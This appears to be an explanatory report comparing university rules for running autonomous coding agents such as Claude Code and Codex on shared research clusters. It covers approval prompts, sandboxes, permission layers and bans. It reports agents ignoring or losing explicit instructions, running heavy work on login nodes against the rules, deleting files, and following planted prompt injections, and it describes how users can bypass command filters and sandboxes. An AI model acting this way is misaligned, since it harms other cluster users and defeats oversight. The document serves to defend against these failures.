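# University laboratory safety rules for running autonomous code-executing agents

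## Agents that run code, and the university offices that make rules

A code-executing agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it run commands, change files, submit computing jobs or use a network on a person's behalf. Two widely used examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both are programmers' tools, but university researchers now use them to run whole experiments, often on computers shared with thousands of colleagues. Universities have long had offices that set conditions for work with chemicals, lasers, shared computers and networks. By late 2026 some of these offices had also written rules for agents, and the rules differed on how much an agent may do while nobody is watching.

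### The agent loop

Coding agents work more simply than their results suggest. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) documents how they work with a small agent called Ark, built for the purpose, whose central loop is 18 lines of code. A program on the researcher's machine, often called the harness, sends a language model the task, a page of standing instructions and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns a request for one tool, for example to read a file or run the tests. The harness runs that tool locally, adds the output to the record and sends the longer record back. This repeats until the model returns a message that it has finished or the harness reaches a preset number of rounds. The harness has to resend the record each time because the model retains nothing between requests.

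Ark can only list, read and search files, run a test suite, and return a proposed change. The agents that researchers use on real projects usually also get a shell, the command line through which a person can do nearly anything their account allows. With a shell, an agent built on the same short loop can access everything the user can. NERSC, a US national computing center for research, tells its users that a coding agent has the same permissions on the center's systems as they do.

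The model usually runs outside the university. *AI Coding Agents* (2026), from USC CARC, the University of Southern California's research computing center, explains that the command-line program runs on the university's machine under the user's account, while the model runs in the provider's cloud. Every round of the loop therefore sends the user's prompt, the relevant file contents, command output, and error messages off campus.

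### Three levels of supervision

At the lowest level of autonomy, the model only suggests code, and a person reads it and decides whether to run it. At the second level, the agent can run commands and submit jobs itself, but it must first stop at an approval prompt and get a person's consent. At the third level, the agent works in an autonomous loop, in which it acts, looks at the result and acts again without a person approving each step.

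The University of Arizona defines that last level most carefully. Its *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* describes an autonomous workflow as one in which an agent may "repeatedly take actions without individual human approval" until it reaches a goal or threshold that the user set. The leading example is an agent that changes code, runs it, evaluates the result and repeats. Under the policy, an ordinary coding assistant becomes an agent when the user lets it execute commands, submit jobs or otherwise operate the machines independently.

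The same software can work at all three levels of supervision. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of the spread of coding agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, describes harnesses that request approval before sensitive actions and users who set them to accept everything. A university could not regulate by level of supervision with a list of approved products, because users can quickly change that setting.

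Approval prompts, which only determine when an agent must ask permission, also offer limited protection. NERSC warns of approval fatigue, in which a user who must approve many routine actions stops reading the prompts, so they no longer protect anything. Its staff therefore recommend a sandbox for more autonomous work, which enforces technical limits on the files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach.

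Written instructions restrict an agent less reliably than checks applied by a program. In *ASCEND*, Liu, Herath and Petersen (2026) describe an agent system they built at North Carolina State and Duke universities to prepare, submit and repair computing jobs. They distinguish site rules given to the agent as instructions, which hold only if the agent follows them, from checks that a program applies mechanically. Their system included such a program, but the agent also had ordinary command-line access and could bypass it. In all four scientific cases they report, the jobs were submitted by the ordinary route, under the researchers' supervision and without the check.

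### Clusters, nodes and schedulers

Much of this work happens on a cluster. The Ohio Supercomputer Center's *HPC Basics* (HPC stands for high-performance computing) defines a node as a single computer or server, and a cluster as many nodes connected so that they can work together. Researchers connect to a cluster through a login node, a shared machine for editing files and preparing work. Login nodes have limited resources, and *What is a cluster*, a beginner's guide from Purdue University's research computing center, warns that they are not suitable for the research computation itself. That computation should run on the cluster's compute nodes.

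The scheduler stands between the two. A researcher submits a job, which is a file of commands with a request for processors, memory and time. On many clusters the scheduler is a program called Slurm. According to SchedMD, which publishes its documentation, Slurm allots compute nodes to users for a period, starts and monitors the work on them, and manages the queue of waiting jobs. A companion program, which the University of Michigan's glossary calls the job manager, ends any job that tries to use too much memory, disk or running time.

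These arrangements leave two gaps that matter for agents. The first is on login nodes, where jobs don't queue, so a heavy program takes processor time directly from everyone else who is logged in. At USC, thousands of people share a handful of these machines. The second is in storage, because a scheduler limits how much of the cluster a job may use but does not inspect what the job does to files. Liu and colleagues point out that a submitted program keeps all the permissions of the user's account unless somebody has separately contained it.

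An agent can also use the cluster without running on it. In *ASCEND*, the agent runs on the researcher's laptop. The researcher logs in once, with a password and a second confirmation, and the agent's tools can reuse that connection for the next eight hours without another login.

### An experiment left running overnight

Suppose a doctoral student starts an agent on her university's cluster at seven in the evening. She tells it to improve her model's accuracy on a fixed test set by editing the training script. After each edit, the agent submits a training job and scores the resulting model. It keeps the edit if the score went up, undoes it if not, and then tries another. She turns off the approval prompts, since nobody will be there to answer them, and goes home.

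The student is invented, but people already run agents this way. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, described an agent he called autoresearch. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments over two days on the training of a small language model. It found 20 improvements, which cut training time by about 11% when Karpathy applied them to a larger model. The method requires one file that the agent may change, one measurable score, and a fixed time limit for each experiment. Tobias Lütke, who runs the software company Shopify, tried it on company data, and the agent completed 37 experiments overnight.

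*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent at University College Dublin that worked on the design of an image-recognition model for about ten weeks. It submitted about 150 jobs to a shared Slurm cluster and used roughly 2,400 hours of GPU time. Working on one experiment at a time, the agent wrote down a hypothesis, edited the code, submitted the job and ended its turn. When the job finished, a small script started the agent again to read the score and either commit or revert the change. The median substantive run took about two and a half hours, and the longest took around six days.

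The two researchers' record of their interventions has nine entries, from handing over the research brief to ending the programme. None is an approval of an individual job, but the researchers did monitor the agent for one to two hours a day during active phases, which is more supervision than the student's agent had overnight. Their instructions also forbade training on the login node, and they had to add a script to block it after the agent broke that rule.

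Several things could go wrong for the student before morning. Staff at Aalto University in Finland warn the users of their own cluster about most of them in *AI Agents on HPC*:

- The agent deletes or overwrites data, hers or another group's, in storage that may have no backup.
- It overloads the shared system, by computing on the login node or by submitting tens of thousands of small jobs.
- It reads a file that contains passwords or access keys and sends the contents to the model's provider or to a stranger.
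- It breaks into machines outside the university, in pursuit of its task or because it read instructions that an attacker had hidden in a web page.
- If someone has connected it to a laboratory instrument, it damages the equipment or injures a person.

The last of these does not arise for a student who only trains models, but agents of the same general design already operate laboratory equipment. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) compares its software experiments with SynAgent, a system that synthesizes materials in a physical laboratory.

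### The offices

The principal investigator (PI), the faculty member who leads the laboratory, is closest to the experiment and answers for the laboratory's work, including what the student does in it. The research computing center runs the cluster and decides who may use it and how. The chief information officer (CIO) runs the university's computing as a whole and at some universities also oversees the research computing center. The chief information security officer (CISO) protects that computing against intrusion and loss of data. Every user of university computers and networks also accepts an acceptable use policy, which sets the general terms of access.

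The environmental health and safety (EHS) office oversees chemical, laser, radiation and other physical hazards on campus. EHS rules can include stop-work authority, the power to halt an activity immediately and decide when it may resume. The University of Michigan's *Safety Management Policy* has a section on this authority. People within departments also have physical safety roles. The University of Michigan's *Research and Academic Safety Policy* (2026) lists roles for safety coordinators and committees in each school, and for "safety accountability leads" appointed by deans or directors. The vice president for research is the university's senior research officer and usually oversees the offices that check that research complies with outside regulations.

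These offices have different sources of authority, and each would see a different part of the student's activity that night. The computing center would see ordinary-looking jobs from a valid account. The CISO's staff might notice odd network traffic, if there was any. An EHS office would have no obvious reason to look unless the agent controlled an instrument. The PI may know only that the student "uses Claude".

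### Operating rules and project review

A university can control research by examining a project and deciding whether it may go ahead, or by setting a baseline operating rule for how every experiment of a certain kind is run, whatever its purpose. For example, the requirement to wear eye protection around a high-powered laser is an operating rule that applies without committee review.

For biological research at Michigan, the Institutional Biosafety Committee reviews and oversees work with biohazardous materials, and the EHS office issues a manual of biosafety guidelines and procedures, according to the university's *Research Security and Compliance* pages. A laboratory deals with the committee about its particular project and uses the manual every day.

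The best-known reviewing body is the institutional review board (IRB), which in the United States examines research on people under a federal regulation called the Common Rule. *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), defines IRB approval as the board's determination that the research has been reviewed and may go ahead within set constraints. Where the regulation requires that approval, the research may not start without it. But the regulation covers only research with human subjects. It defines a human subject as "a living individual" about whom the investigator obtains information or biological samples by intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information or samples the investigator uses. If the student's data are public photographs of birds, the board has nothing to review, no matter how much damage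 the agent could do to the cluster.

University guidance on agents takes the same approach. The University of Kansas' *AI Agents* advisory, last updated in June 2026, requires IRB review for research with agents when the research involves human subjects, identifiable data or other regulated activities. So a student who trained her model on identifiable patient records would need IRB review because of the records, whether or not she used an agent.

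Some scholars think ethics review should cover more. Levi, Bernstein and Waeiss (2022), in *Broadening the Ethical Scope*, observe that many IRBs decline to review AI research that does not directly involve human subjects, and that the federal rules tell boards to disregard the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. At Stanford they introduced an Ethics and Society Review Board, which examines proposals for risks to society before a large AI institute on campus releases grant money. This fills a real gap, but such a panel would focus on who might misuse the student's model or suffer from its errors. It would meet months before the overnight run and have little reason to ask which directories an agent can write to.

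Case-by-case review is also a poor fit for the loop. The Dublin agent tried about a hundred hypotheses in ten weeks, and neither of its supervisors could have described most of them in advance. A committee could approve the general programme, but the risks listed above depend on permissions, limits and supervision, which are much the same from one agent experiment to the next. A standing rule is therefore a good way to govern them. This leaves open which office should write the rule and how strict it should be.

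### Four views

Purdue's research computing center, in *Acceptable Use & Etiquette*, holds that existing rules already cover the student's agent and that she is responsible for everything it does, as if she had typed the commands herself. USC CARC believes the computing center should build limits into its own systems, so that certain commands fail or wait for approval whatever the user intended. Arizona does not allow unattended agents on its shared research clusters, which would rule out the overnight run there. A fourth approach, based on chemical and laser safety, would be for universities to manage agent experiments like hazardous laboratory work, with training, written procedures and an office that can order a halt.

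## View one: the researcher answers for the agent under existing rules

An agent on a university cluster acts through a researcher's account, so the terms of use she accepted already make her responsible for what it does. On this view, the university does not need separate rules for agents.

Purdue University has worked out this position in the most detail. Its Rosen Center for Advanced Computing (RCAC) says that running an agent "does not change the rules" and that the user answers for each command as if she had typed it. RCAC describes its stance as "proactive engagement, not prohibition", and its staff write files that explain each cluster to the agents running on it.

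### Rules and advice at Purdue

Most of the center's rules for agents already applied to people. Any nontrivial computation must go through the Slurm scheduler with an explicit time limit. Heavy work must not run on the login nodes, and sensitive data must not be stored where other users can read them. If an agent affects the system or other users, staff may stop it without notice, as they would any disruptive program. One rule does address the way agents work, by requiring users to make the agent pause for their consent before it deletes files, overwrites data or does anything else that is hard to undo.

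A time limit ends a single job, but an agent in a loop can submit another. RCAC's *Best Practices & Limitations* gives the example of an agent that keeps resubmitting a failing GPU job and uses up the laboratory's allocation of computing time within hours. It advises users to watch the balance, not to let an agent submit jobs unattended, and not to switch off all approvals on a shared system. These are recommendations, however, and the rules page does not forbid unattended submission. A researcher who lets an agent submit jobs overnight therefore ignores the center's advice without clearly breaking its rules.

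University-wide policy supplies the penalties. Purdue University's *Acceptable Use of IT Resources and Information Assets (VII.A.4)* (2017) makes users "responsible for the actions performed on their accounts" and allows sanctions up to expulsion or termination. It also prohibits using so much of a shared resource that others lose reasonable access. Purdue's *High Performance Computing (HPC) Security (S-33)* (2026) requires every research user of a cluster to belong to an allocation owned by a PI, who has direct oversight of that user's work. The standard does not mention agents, but on this view its existing rules are enough.

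### The same principle at other universities

The Center for High Throughput Computing (CHTC) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison does not accept "the agent did it" as an excuse. It holds users responsible for any storage problems, scheduler load, file changes and exposed credentials that result from an agent's commands. Aalto University tells users that the person operating the agent is always responsible. In its *Agentic AI Guidance*, the University of Vermont asks people to treat an agent's actions as their own, and FASRC, Harvard's research computing group, has the same rule. Syracuse University's *Research Computing Good Neighbor Policy* makes users responsible for everything under their account, "whether you were at the keyboard or not", which covers unattended agents. The University of Arizona bans autonomous workflows but still expects users to stay aware and in control of AI-assisted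 activity.

There is much less agreement on how much freedom the responsible user has. CHTC lets agents edit scripts, explain errors, prepare jobs and troubleshoot workflows on its Access Point, the shared machine from which users submit jobs. It says users should not let agents run large computations there, query the job queue in tight loops, or "run unattended for long periods". In June 2026 CHTC labelled the page containing this guidance a first draft of recommendations, although these limits read like prohibitions.

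Aalto's guidance is almost entirely advice. Its staff present it as a table of twelve topics, most of them risks with suggested precautions. For example, they suggest installing what the agent needs before starting it, to guard against malicious software packages, and using backups and version control to guard against lost files. They warn in one entry that Aalto has no officially approved way to use agents on its systems, yet they run a login node specifically for coding agents and invite users to discuss how they use agents. The only firm power they reserve is to stop agent processes without notice if a login node becomes unstable.

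The University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Dos and Do Nots* rules out unsupervised actions that involve sensitive data, money or system changes. For other work, the university advises people to give an agent only the access its task requires and to review what it does before, during and after. Both Vermont pages are early releases and may change.

The University of Minnesota relies least on the user. Although its *Artificial Intelligence* is subtitled "Agentic AI Risks and User Responsibilities", it assigns most duties to the university's information security staff. They must review how a vendor's product will use university data, and repeat the review if that use changes significantly or the product changes, particularly when a new model version is released. Taken literally, this would require a new review every time a provider updated the model behind a coding agent.

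### The case for leaving the rules alone

The view's main strength is clear responsibility. When an agent deletes a directory, the university can hold the account holder responsible, because that person chose the task, granted the access and could have stayed to watch. It does not have to divide blame among the model's provider, the maker of the harness and whoever wrote the web page the agent had just read. A committee's approval might even make researchers less careful, because they could point to it if something went wrong.

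Researchers also know these rules already. At Purdue, they must complete any required training before they use a cluster. RCAC's *Context Files (/etc/agents.d)*, written for agents, state that everything an agent does is attributable to its user and charged to her allocation. But agents don't load these files automatically, so each user has to connect them to her own agent on every cluster she uses, according to RCAC's *Shared Context*.

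Existing rules apply immediately, even to products that did not exist when the university wrote them. Purdue's acceptable use policy dates from 2017 and needed no amendment to cover Claude Code. Guidance written for particular products goes out of date much faster. In August 2026 the center's rules page referred users to the center's own published permission settings for each agent. By November the center had stopped publishing those settings and linked to each product's own controls instead.

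Finally, general rules do not single out a technology. A badly written shell script can also submit ten thousand jobs or delete the wrong directory, and a university that regulates these effects doesn't have to decide what counts as an agent. Purdue University makes the clearest case for existing rules but doesn't follow this principle consistently. Its *Artificial Intelligence Use (VII.A.5)* (2025) places AI tools under the acceptable use policy, but adds a new requirement to review any AI tool that is not on the university's approved list. A student's own shell script would not trigger that review.

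### Damage that comes before blame

Holding someone accountable prevents harm only if that person can see it coming and stop it. The center warns on its rules page that an agent can issue commands faster than its user can read them. Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, measured the pace on Harvard's research cluster in July 2026. Agents issued a median of 3.5 commands a minute, about 21 times the human rate. A person could read one command every 17 seconds for a while, but nobody is going to read the roughly 2,500 commands an agent would issue at that pace over a twelve-hour night.

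Some of the commands that agents ran at Harvard were dangerous. One bulk-deletion command takes the name of its target folder from a variable, and in 3.5% of its uses the variable was empty. This figure doesn't measure how many files were lost, but an attentive person would want to catch such a slip. Agents also ran computations directly on the login nodes, even though the cluster's rules for users clearly prohibited it.

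Sanctions cannot restore deleted files. Purdue takes automatic snapshots of home directories but does not back up scratch storage, where running jobs keep their working data. If the files belonged to another research group, that group could not expect the university to make up for the loss, because the acceptable use policy disclaims responsibility for data lost through a user's error. The power to stop an agent without notice helps when the agent is visibly slowing down a login node, but it does little when an agent overwrites results in its user's own directory, because that activity looks the same on the system as a researcher's ordinary work.

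### Actions nobody foresaw

The rule can also be unfair to the student. She may have to answer for an action that she did not request or foresee, and she may be unable to find out later why it happened. Zheng and colleagues report that agents leave little record of why they changed a piece of code or which run produced a given result. Agents and people at Harvard share accounts, so the researchers had to infer whether a person or an agent had issued a command by looking at the program that started it. Li (2026) points out in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* that account records cannot show whether the user asked for an action or the agent was following instructions that an attacker had planted in a file.

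It seems reasonable to expect the student to report the damage and help repair it, even if she had no idea it would happen. Whether to punish her is a separate question. Suppose one student turned off every safeguard, while another supervised her agent closely and it still followed a hidden instruction in a software package. A rule that makes users responsible for actions taken through their accounts holds both equally responsible, though only the first was careless. Under Purdue's policy, violations "may" lead to sanctions, so the university can treat the two students differently, but the policy contains no standard of care for running an agent.

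### The view's reply

*Hello Computer* (Lentner, 2026) gives the best answer to the worry about speed. Lentner, the principal AI scientist at Purdue's computing center, argues that agents speed up errors but don't make them larger. An agent with shell access can wipe a project directory, but a student can make the same mistake. Clusters already limit such accidents with restricted permissions, quotas on computing time, caps on the number of jobs and confirmation prompts. Lentner concludes that centers should strengthen these protections instead of inventing new ones for agents.

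As for foresight, a defender of the view could answer that the student knew the program was fallible when she decided to give it full use of her account and go home. She is responsible for that decision, whatever the agent did afterwards.

Facilities can also keep better records. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *PegasusAI Studio*, built a web gateway to shared computing in which agents run under the user's identity and submit jobs with her credentials. The facility can attribute each action to a user and limit it to what she is allowed to do, and she has approval controls over actions that change the state of the system. This ties actions more closely to accounts, but it doesn't meet Li's objection, because an agent that has followed a planted instruction still acts under the user's name. Lentner himself leaves open whether agents and people should one day have separate identities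 with different levels of access.

His argument about pace is only partly convincing. A person who deletes the wrong folder will often notice before deleting ten more, so an agent's speed can increase the total damage even when each mistake is ordinary. Of the protections he lists, quotas and file permissions apply whatever the user does, but confirmation prompts work only if she leaves them on.

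Purdue's RCAC warns that running an agent in a container, a packaged software environment, does not protect users' files on its systems, because the agent can still write to their home and scratch directories. The agents' built-in sandboxes are often unavailable on login nodes. RCAC therefore tells users to treat approval settings as the main control. These are also the settings that users have most reason to turn off when they run an agent overnight.

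### The overnight experiment under this view

At Purdue, the student's training runs would be ordinary Slurm jobs, and she could meet the scheduling rule by setting a time limit on each one. Turning off every approval prompt would break the rule on destructive actions. She could comply by letting the agent edit its training script and submit jobs freely, as long as it still had to ask before deleting or overwriting anything else. If it asked overnight, the experiment would wait until she woke up. This arrangement would still go against the center's advice about unattended submission.

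At Wisconsin, the researcher's jobs could run all night, but under the guidance she should not leave the agent unattended on the Access Point for that long. Aalto's staff would advise her against relying on a long unsupervised session on the login node, where they might have to kill the agent and she could lose unsaved work.

If a researcher at Purdue came back to find that her agent had emptied a folder shared with her laboratory, she would have to answer for it as if she had deleted the files herself. Her PI, who oversaw her work, would also have to explain the deletion. If the folder was on scratch storage, the laboratory could recover the data only if someone had kept a copy.

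## View two: the computing center should build limits into its systems

Purdue's computing center leaves researchers to remember the rules for agents and configure their own agents to follow them. On the second view, the center should build the rules into its systems. If nobody may train a model on a login node, an agent's attempt to do so should fail, even if its user has never read the rule.

Computing centers differ in how they protect passwords and keys. NSF NCAR, the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, asks users not to run an assistant in a directory that holds private keys, and to tell it which paths to ignore. At the University of Southern California (USC), the agent program will not open a user's private SSH keys, the files that let her log in to other machines. USC's restriction protects these keys even if a tired student forgets the kind of precautions NCAR recommends.

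Instructions to the agent can also get lost. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. In 56 of the reports, the model had failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 28 of those, the harness had cut the instruction while shortening the record of a long session, so even a better model could not have followed it. People post such reports when something has gone wrong, so these numbers don't show how common the failures are, but an agent running overnight could lose instructions in the same way.

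### Three layers at USC

By July 2026, USC CARC had installed controls for Claude Code and Codex on both of its clusters, Discovery and Endeavour. The controls take effect whenever a user starts either program on a login or compute node, and users don't have to set anything up.

The first layer is a file of cluster rules that the model receives in every session. It explains what each file system is for, how login nodes differ from compute nodes, how to check an account before submitting a job, and which files to leave alone. The center describes this layer as guidance rather than a hard stop. It probably helps most with errors caused by missing information, since a general-purpose model has no other source for USC's storage quotas.

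The second layer is a fixed list of rules that allow an action, deny it or require the user's approval first. The agent program applies the list, so it works even when the model doesn't follow the first file. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the approval rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match. A user therefore can't cancel a denial by adding a permission. USC keeps these rules in files that only administrators can change and has turned off the mode that skips all prompts. Anthropic lets administrators do this through managed settings that users cannot override.

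The third layer is a small program that runs before each shell or file action the agent proposes. It reads the command or path and blocks the action, asks the user or lets it through. Its rules can depend on circumstances in ways a fixed list can't easily express. For example, the same training command is wrong on a login node but right on a compute node. The program also writes every decision to an audit log. Such a log would have helped at Harvard, where Zheng and colleagues had to infer whether a person or an agent had issued each command.

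Together, the layers treat an agent's actions as follows:

| Response | Actions |
|---|---|
| Block | Starting heavy work on a login node, such as distributed model training or a notebook server; aiming a destructive command at another group's project directory; reading private SSH keys; writing to system files |
| Ask the user | Running an ordinary Python script on a login node; submitting a Slurm job; pushing code to a remote repository; reading other credential files or shell startup files |
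| Allow | Editing files; routine version-control commands; routine commands that load software |

When the program blocks heavy work, it returns a message directing the agent to move the work into a Slurm allocation, so the agent can often fix the problem without help. The user sees each job script before it goes to the scheduler and can check the account and resources the script requests.

USC's rule on other groups' directories is stricter than the cluster's file permissions. A researcher with write access to a collaborator's folder could empty it herself, but her agent may not. This departs from Purdue's principle that an agent's command counts as the user's own, although USC describes its rules as good practice on any shared system, with or without an agent.

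USC CARC tested the third layer in two stages. First, an automated test sent the program hundreds of made-up tool calls and confirmed that it gave the expected answer to each, without running any of the commands. Then, during a maintenance window, staff ran the agents through more than sixty real scenarios on the cluster and adjusted the rules in response. The real scenarios could reveal problems that staff hadn't thought to include in the automated test. But because staff adjusted the rules to fit those scenarios, they would need new ones to measure how often the finished version makes mistakes. For now, the center asks users to report anything that blocks legitimate work.

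### Sandboxes and approval prompts

NERSC pairs approval prompts with a sandbox because users who see too many prompts stop reading them. The sandbox limits what an agent can do, and an approval policy sets when the agent must stop and ask before crossing a boundary. The agent can do routine work inside the sandbox without asking, so users are more likely to read the few remaining prompts properly.

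NERSC describes three common modes for running agents. In read-only mode, an agent can inspect files but not change them. In workspace-write mode, it can edit files and run routine commands inside one project directory, and must ask before doing anything more. Full-access mode removes the technical limits. NERSC recommends workspace-write mode for its Perlmutter supercomputer. The user starts the agent in a working directory, copies in any shared files she wants it to change, and saves versions often. The agent can still read everything she can. NERSC adds that any program the agent starts should inherit the same limits, or the boundary will be much weaker than it appears.

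The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected give a rough idea of how much it would help to limit where an agent can write. Of the 207 reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved harm outside the project directory, with 15% affecting system files, 14% the user's other files, and 13% secrets. The limit should prevent most of the harm to files, but an agent could still read secrets. More than half of the reports concerned harm confined to the project itself, and saved versions matter more than the boundary in those cases because the agent is supposed to make changes there.

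NERSC says it wants people to supervise models and stay in control. It tells users who want to run an agent in full-access mode without prompts to put it in a container with no network access and with read-only access to the shared data it needs. Taken literally, this rule would cut the agent off from a model in a provider's cloud, so the center would have to host a model itself or make an exception for the model's address.

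Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California has built a sandbox of this kind, called Blackhole. It confines Claude Code, Codex or another agent to listed directories and network addresses. By default, the agent can reach only the services that supply its model. The laboratory's security officers must approve any other address, for one user or for a group, and users download the software and code they need before they start. LLNL is a nuclear weapons laboratory and can ask its staff to accept this inconvenience more easily than a university can.

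### How closely people read prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

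These testers had none of their own files at stake, and a student whose thesis data were on the disk might read more carefully. Anthropic was also promoting a feature that replaces prompts. But other research has similar findings. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 repeat reviewers. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over that period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

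This makes the middle row of USC's table the weakest. A researcher who has approved forty harmless Python scripts by the evening may approve a badly written job just as quickly. Fewer prompts would help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that letting commands run freely inside a sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%, but adds that this is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly. Asking users to approve whole plans may also help, since Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, against 3% of requests for single actions. A center could have the user approve one plan for the whole night, with a cap on computing time, instead of each job.

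Auto mode, the feature Anthropic was promoting, replaces the person with a second automated check that judges each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. It let through about 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, far fewer than the testers did. Auto mode does not have to weaken a center's own rules, because Claude Code applies fixed denials before this check runs.

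### The comparison with a laser interlock

Many laboratories with high-powered lasers have an interlock that shuts off the beam when someone opens the door. It protects even visitors who know nothing about lasers. USC's block on heavy work has the same appeal, because it protects hundreds of people on the login node from a mistake by one user's agent without requiring them to do anything.

But USC's live check examines the text of a proposed command, whereas an interlock acts on the beam itself. Zhong and colleagues found such filters unreliable because a command's wording often does not reveal what it will do to files. Zheng and colleagues also consider command filters insufficient by themselves and want checks in the operating system, beneath the agent, though they warn that strict limits could block legitimate science. File permissions, storage quotas and job time limits are closer to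 real interlocks, since they apply to every program running under the account.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that moves more of the protection into the system itself. It holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and it shows the agent what each command did. In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes stayed in the separate area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as they did without it and interrupted the user less. With a system like this, a student could review one list of changes in the morning instead of approving hundreds of commands overnight. YoloFS can't undo some kinds of damage, such as the leak of a password outside the university. It is also a research prototype, and a cluster would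 need to apply it on every compute node where the agent's jobs run.

### Where the limits stop

USC CARC acknowledges that the main weakness of its system is that its settings govern only the supported program, and a user can install her own copy. A laser laboratory would have the same problem if it had a second laser that wasn't connected to the door interlock. The center says a hard boundary across the whole cluster also needs controls on the network and on credentials.

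According to RCAC's *Harness Settings (Retired)*, Purdue's computing center withdrew its published permission settings after review and testing because a system-wide file does not reliably control the copies of agent software that users install. The center had described the settings as deployed and enforced on its clusters.

USC and Purdue recognized the same problem and made opposite choices. USC's choice looks better for preventing accidents. A student who starts the center's program without thinking about its settings is safer with a default that blocks the worst mistakes, even if others could do without it. How much this helps depends on how many people use the supplied program. At NERSC, users install Claude Code in their own home directories, and the center's advice on modes is not binding. Purdue was right, though, to stop calling its settings enforced, because other research groups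 might skip their backups if they believed that no agent on the cluster could touch their files.

*Using coding agents on Alps*, from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), warns that a sandbox usually covers only the machine where the agent is running, not the Slurm jobs it submits. CSCS points users to two early-stage tools that take over job submission and also apply a sandbox on the compute node. It also describes a simpler setup where the agent runs in a container on a compute node without access to Slurm, so it cannot start new jobs.

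Containers differ from one center to another, and Purdue's do not protect the user's files by default. The Kempner Institute's *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster* tells users of a Harvard research cluster to avoid the mode that skips all prompts. Anthropic recommends that mode only in isolated environments without internet access, but the cluster's compute nodes can reach the internet. NERSC's advice therefore works only where someone has checked what the container can read, write and connect to.

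A center that builds such controls into its machines also has to keep testing them for as long as it offers the agents, because the programs differ and change quickly. USC's controls cover two programs, while Zhong and colleagues compared six and found that their built-in protections all differed. Anthropic announced a new default mode for Claude Code three weeks after USC last updated its description of the controls.

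### The overnight experiment under this view

At USC, the student could not turn off the approval prompts in the supported program. Her agent would edit the training script, prepare the first job and then stop to ask for permission to submit it. With nobody there to answer, it would have trained nothing by morning. Unlike Arizona, USC has not prohibited unattended agents, but a prompt at each submission has much the same effect on an experiment that depends on submitting jobs.

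A center that wanted to allow the run could combine NERSC's container, Livermore's list of network addresses and the Swiss arrangement without Slurm. The student would reserve one GPU for ten hours and start the agent there. The agent could write to a copy of her training script and to one output folder. It could read the training data and the test set but not change them, and it could connect only to its model. It would edit, train and score without asking anyone until the reservation ran out.

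With these limits, the agent could still spoil its own output or spend the night on a useless idea. The GPU would also stand idle while the agent edited code, and the student's laboratory would pay for that time. But the agent could not delete another group's data or fill the queue with thousands of jobs. Few doctoral students could set up these limits correctly at the end of a working day, so the center would have to provide them ready-made.

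## View three: unattended agents should stay off shared machines

Controls like USC's need new tests whenever the agent programs change. The University of Arizona avoids that work by prohibiting autonomous AI workflows on its research clusters, even when a researcher has carefully confined them.

Other cluster operators were weighing the same step in 2026. In May, Clapham (2026) of the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a genomics center in England, posted *HPC meets agentic AI tools, any advice / thoughts?* to a cluster computing mailing list, asking how people were handling the risks of agents. Clapham found the community split. Some operators gave agents completely separate access, some refused them, and others were "advancing with hope as a strategy".

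### Arizona's policy

The policy covers AI software that works through a user's account, credentials or computing allocation, so an agent on a researcher's own laptop falls under it once it sends commands to the cluster. The University of Arizona prohibits any workflow in which an agent may keep acting without a person approving each action. Its examples include the loop of editing, running and scoring code, as well as agents that resubmit jobs based on earlier results, change their resource requests and try again, repeatedly edit a dataset, or create and direct other agents.

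Each step needs its own approval. A student who approved a whole plan in the evening, with a cap on computing time, would still break the rule if the agent then carried out the plan alone.

She also could not satisfy it by telling the agent never to delete files or submit more than ten jobs. Arizona does not accept safeguards as human oversight if they exist "only in prompts or agent instructions". This is the best-supported part of the policy, because many of the failures that Zhong and colleagues collected involved an agent ignoring or losing an explicit instruction. The ban makes no exception for safeguards that a program enforces, such as a sandbox, although the wording might seem to leave room for them.

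Arizona's reasons are that agents can do things the researcher did not intend, start large numbers of processes or jobs, use up resources unexpectedly, and change or delete data. Their behavior may also be probabilistic, so the same request can lead to different commands on different runs, and staff may struggle to work out what happened.

A draft of LUMI's *AI agent guide*, written for users of a European supercomputer in Finland, warns that tools that query the Slurm scheduler every few seconds can slow it for everyone or stop it responding. LUMI's staff report that such accidents have happened, but do not attribute them to AI agents. Their response was narrower than Arizona's. They still allow agents, with precautions, but prohibited rapid querying and blocked users who had overloaded the system until those users could prove they had fixed their tools.

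Arizona's staff may immediately end an autonomous workflow and its jobs. They may also act when activity looks "consistent with an autonomous or improperly supervised AI agent" and they cannot yet tell what the user intended. They contact the user afterwards, when practical. Researchers can lose access to the clusters for repeated or significant violations.

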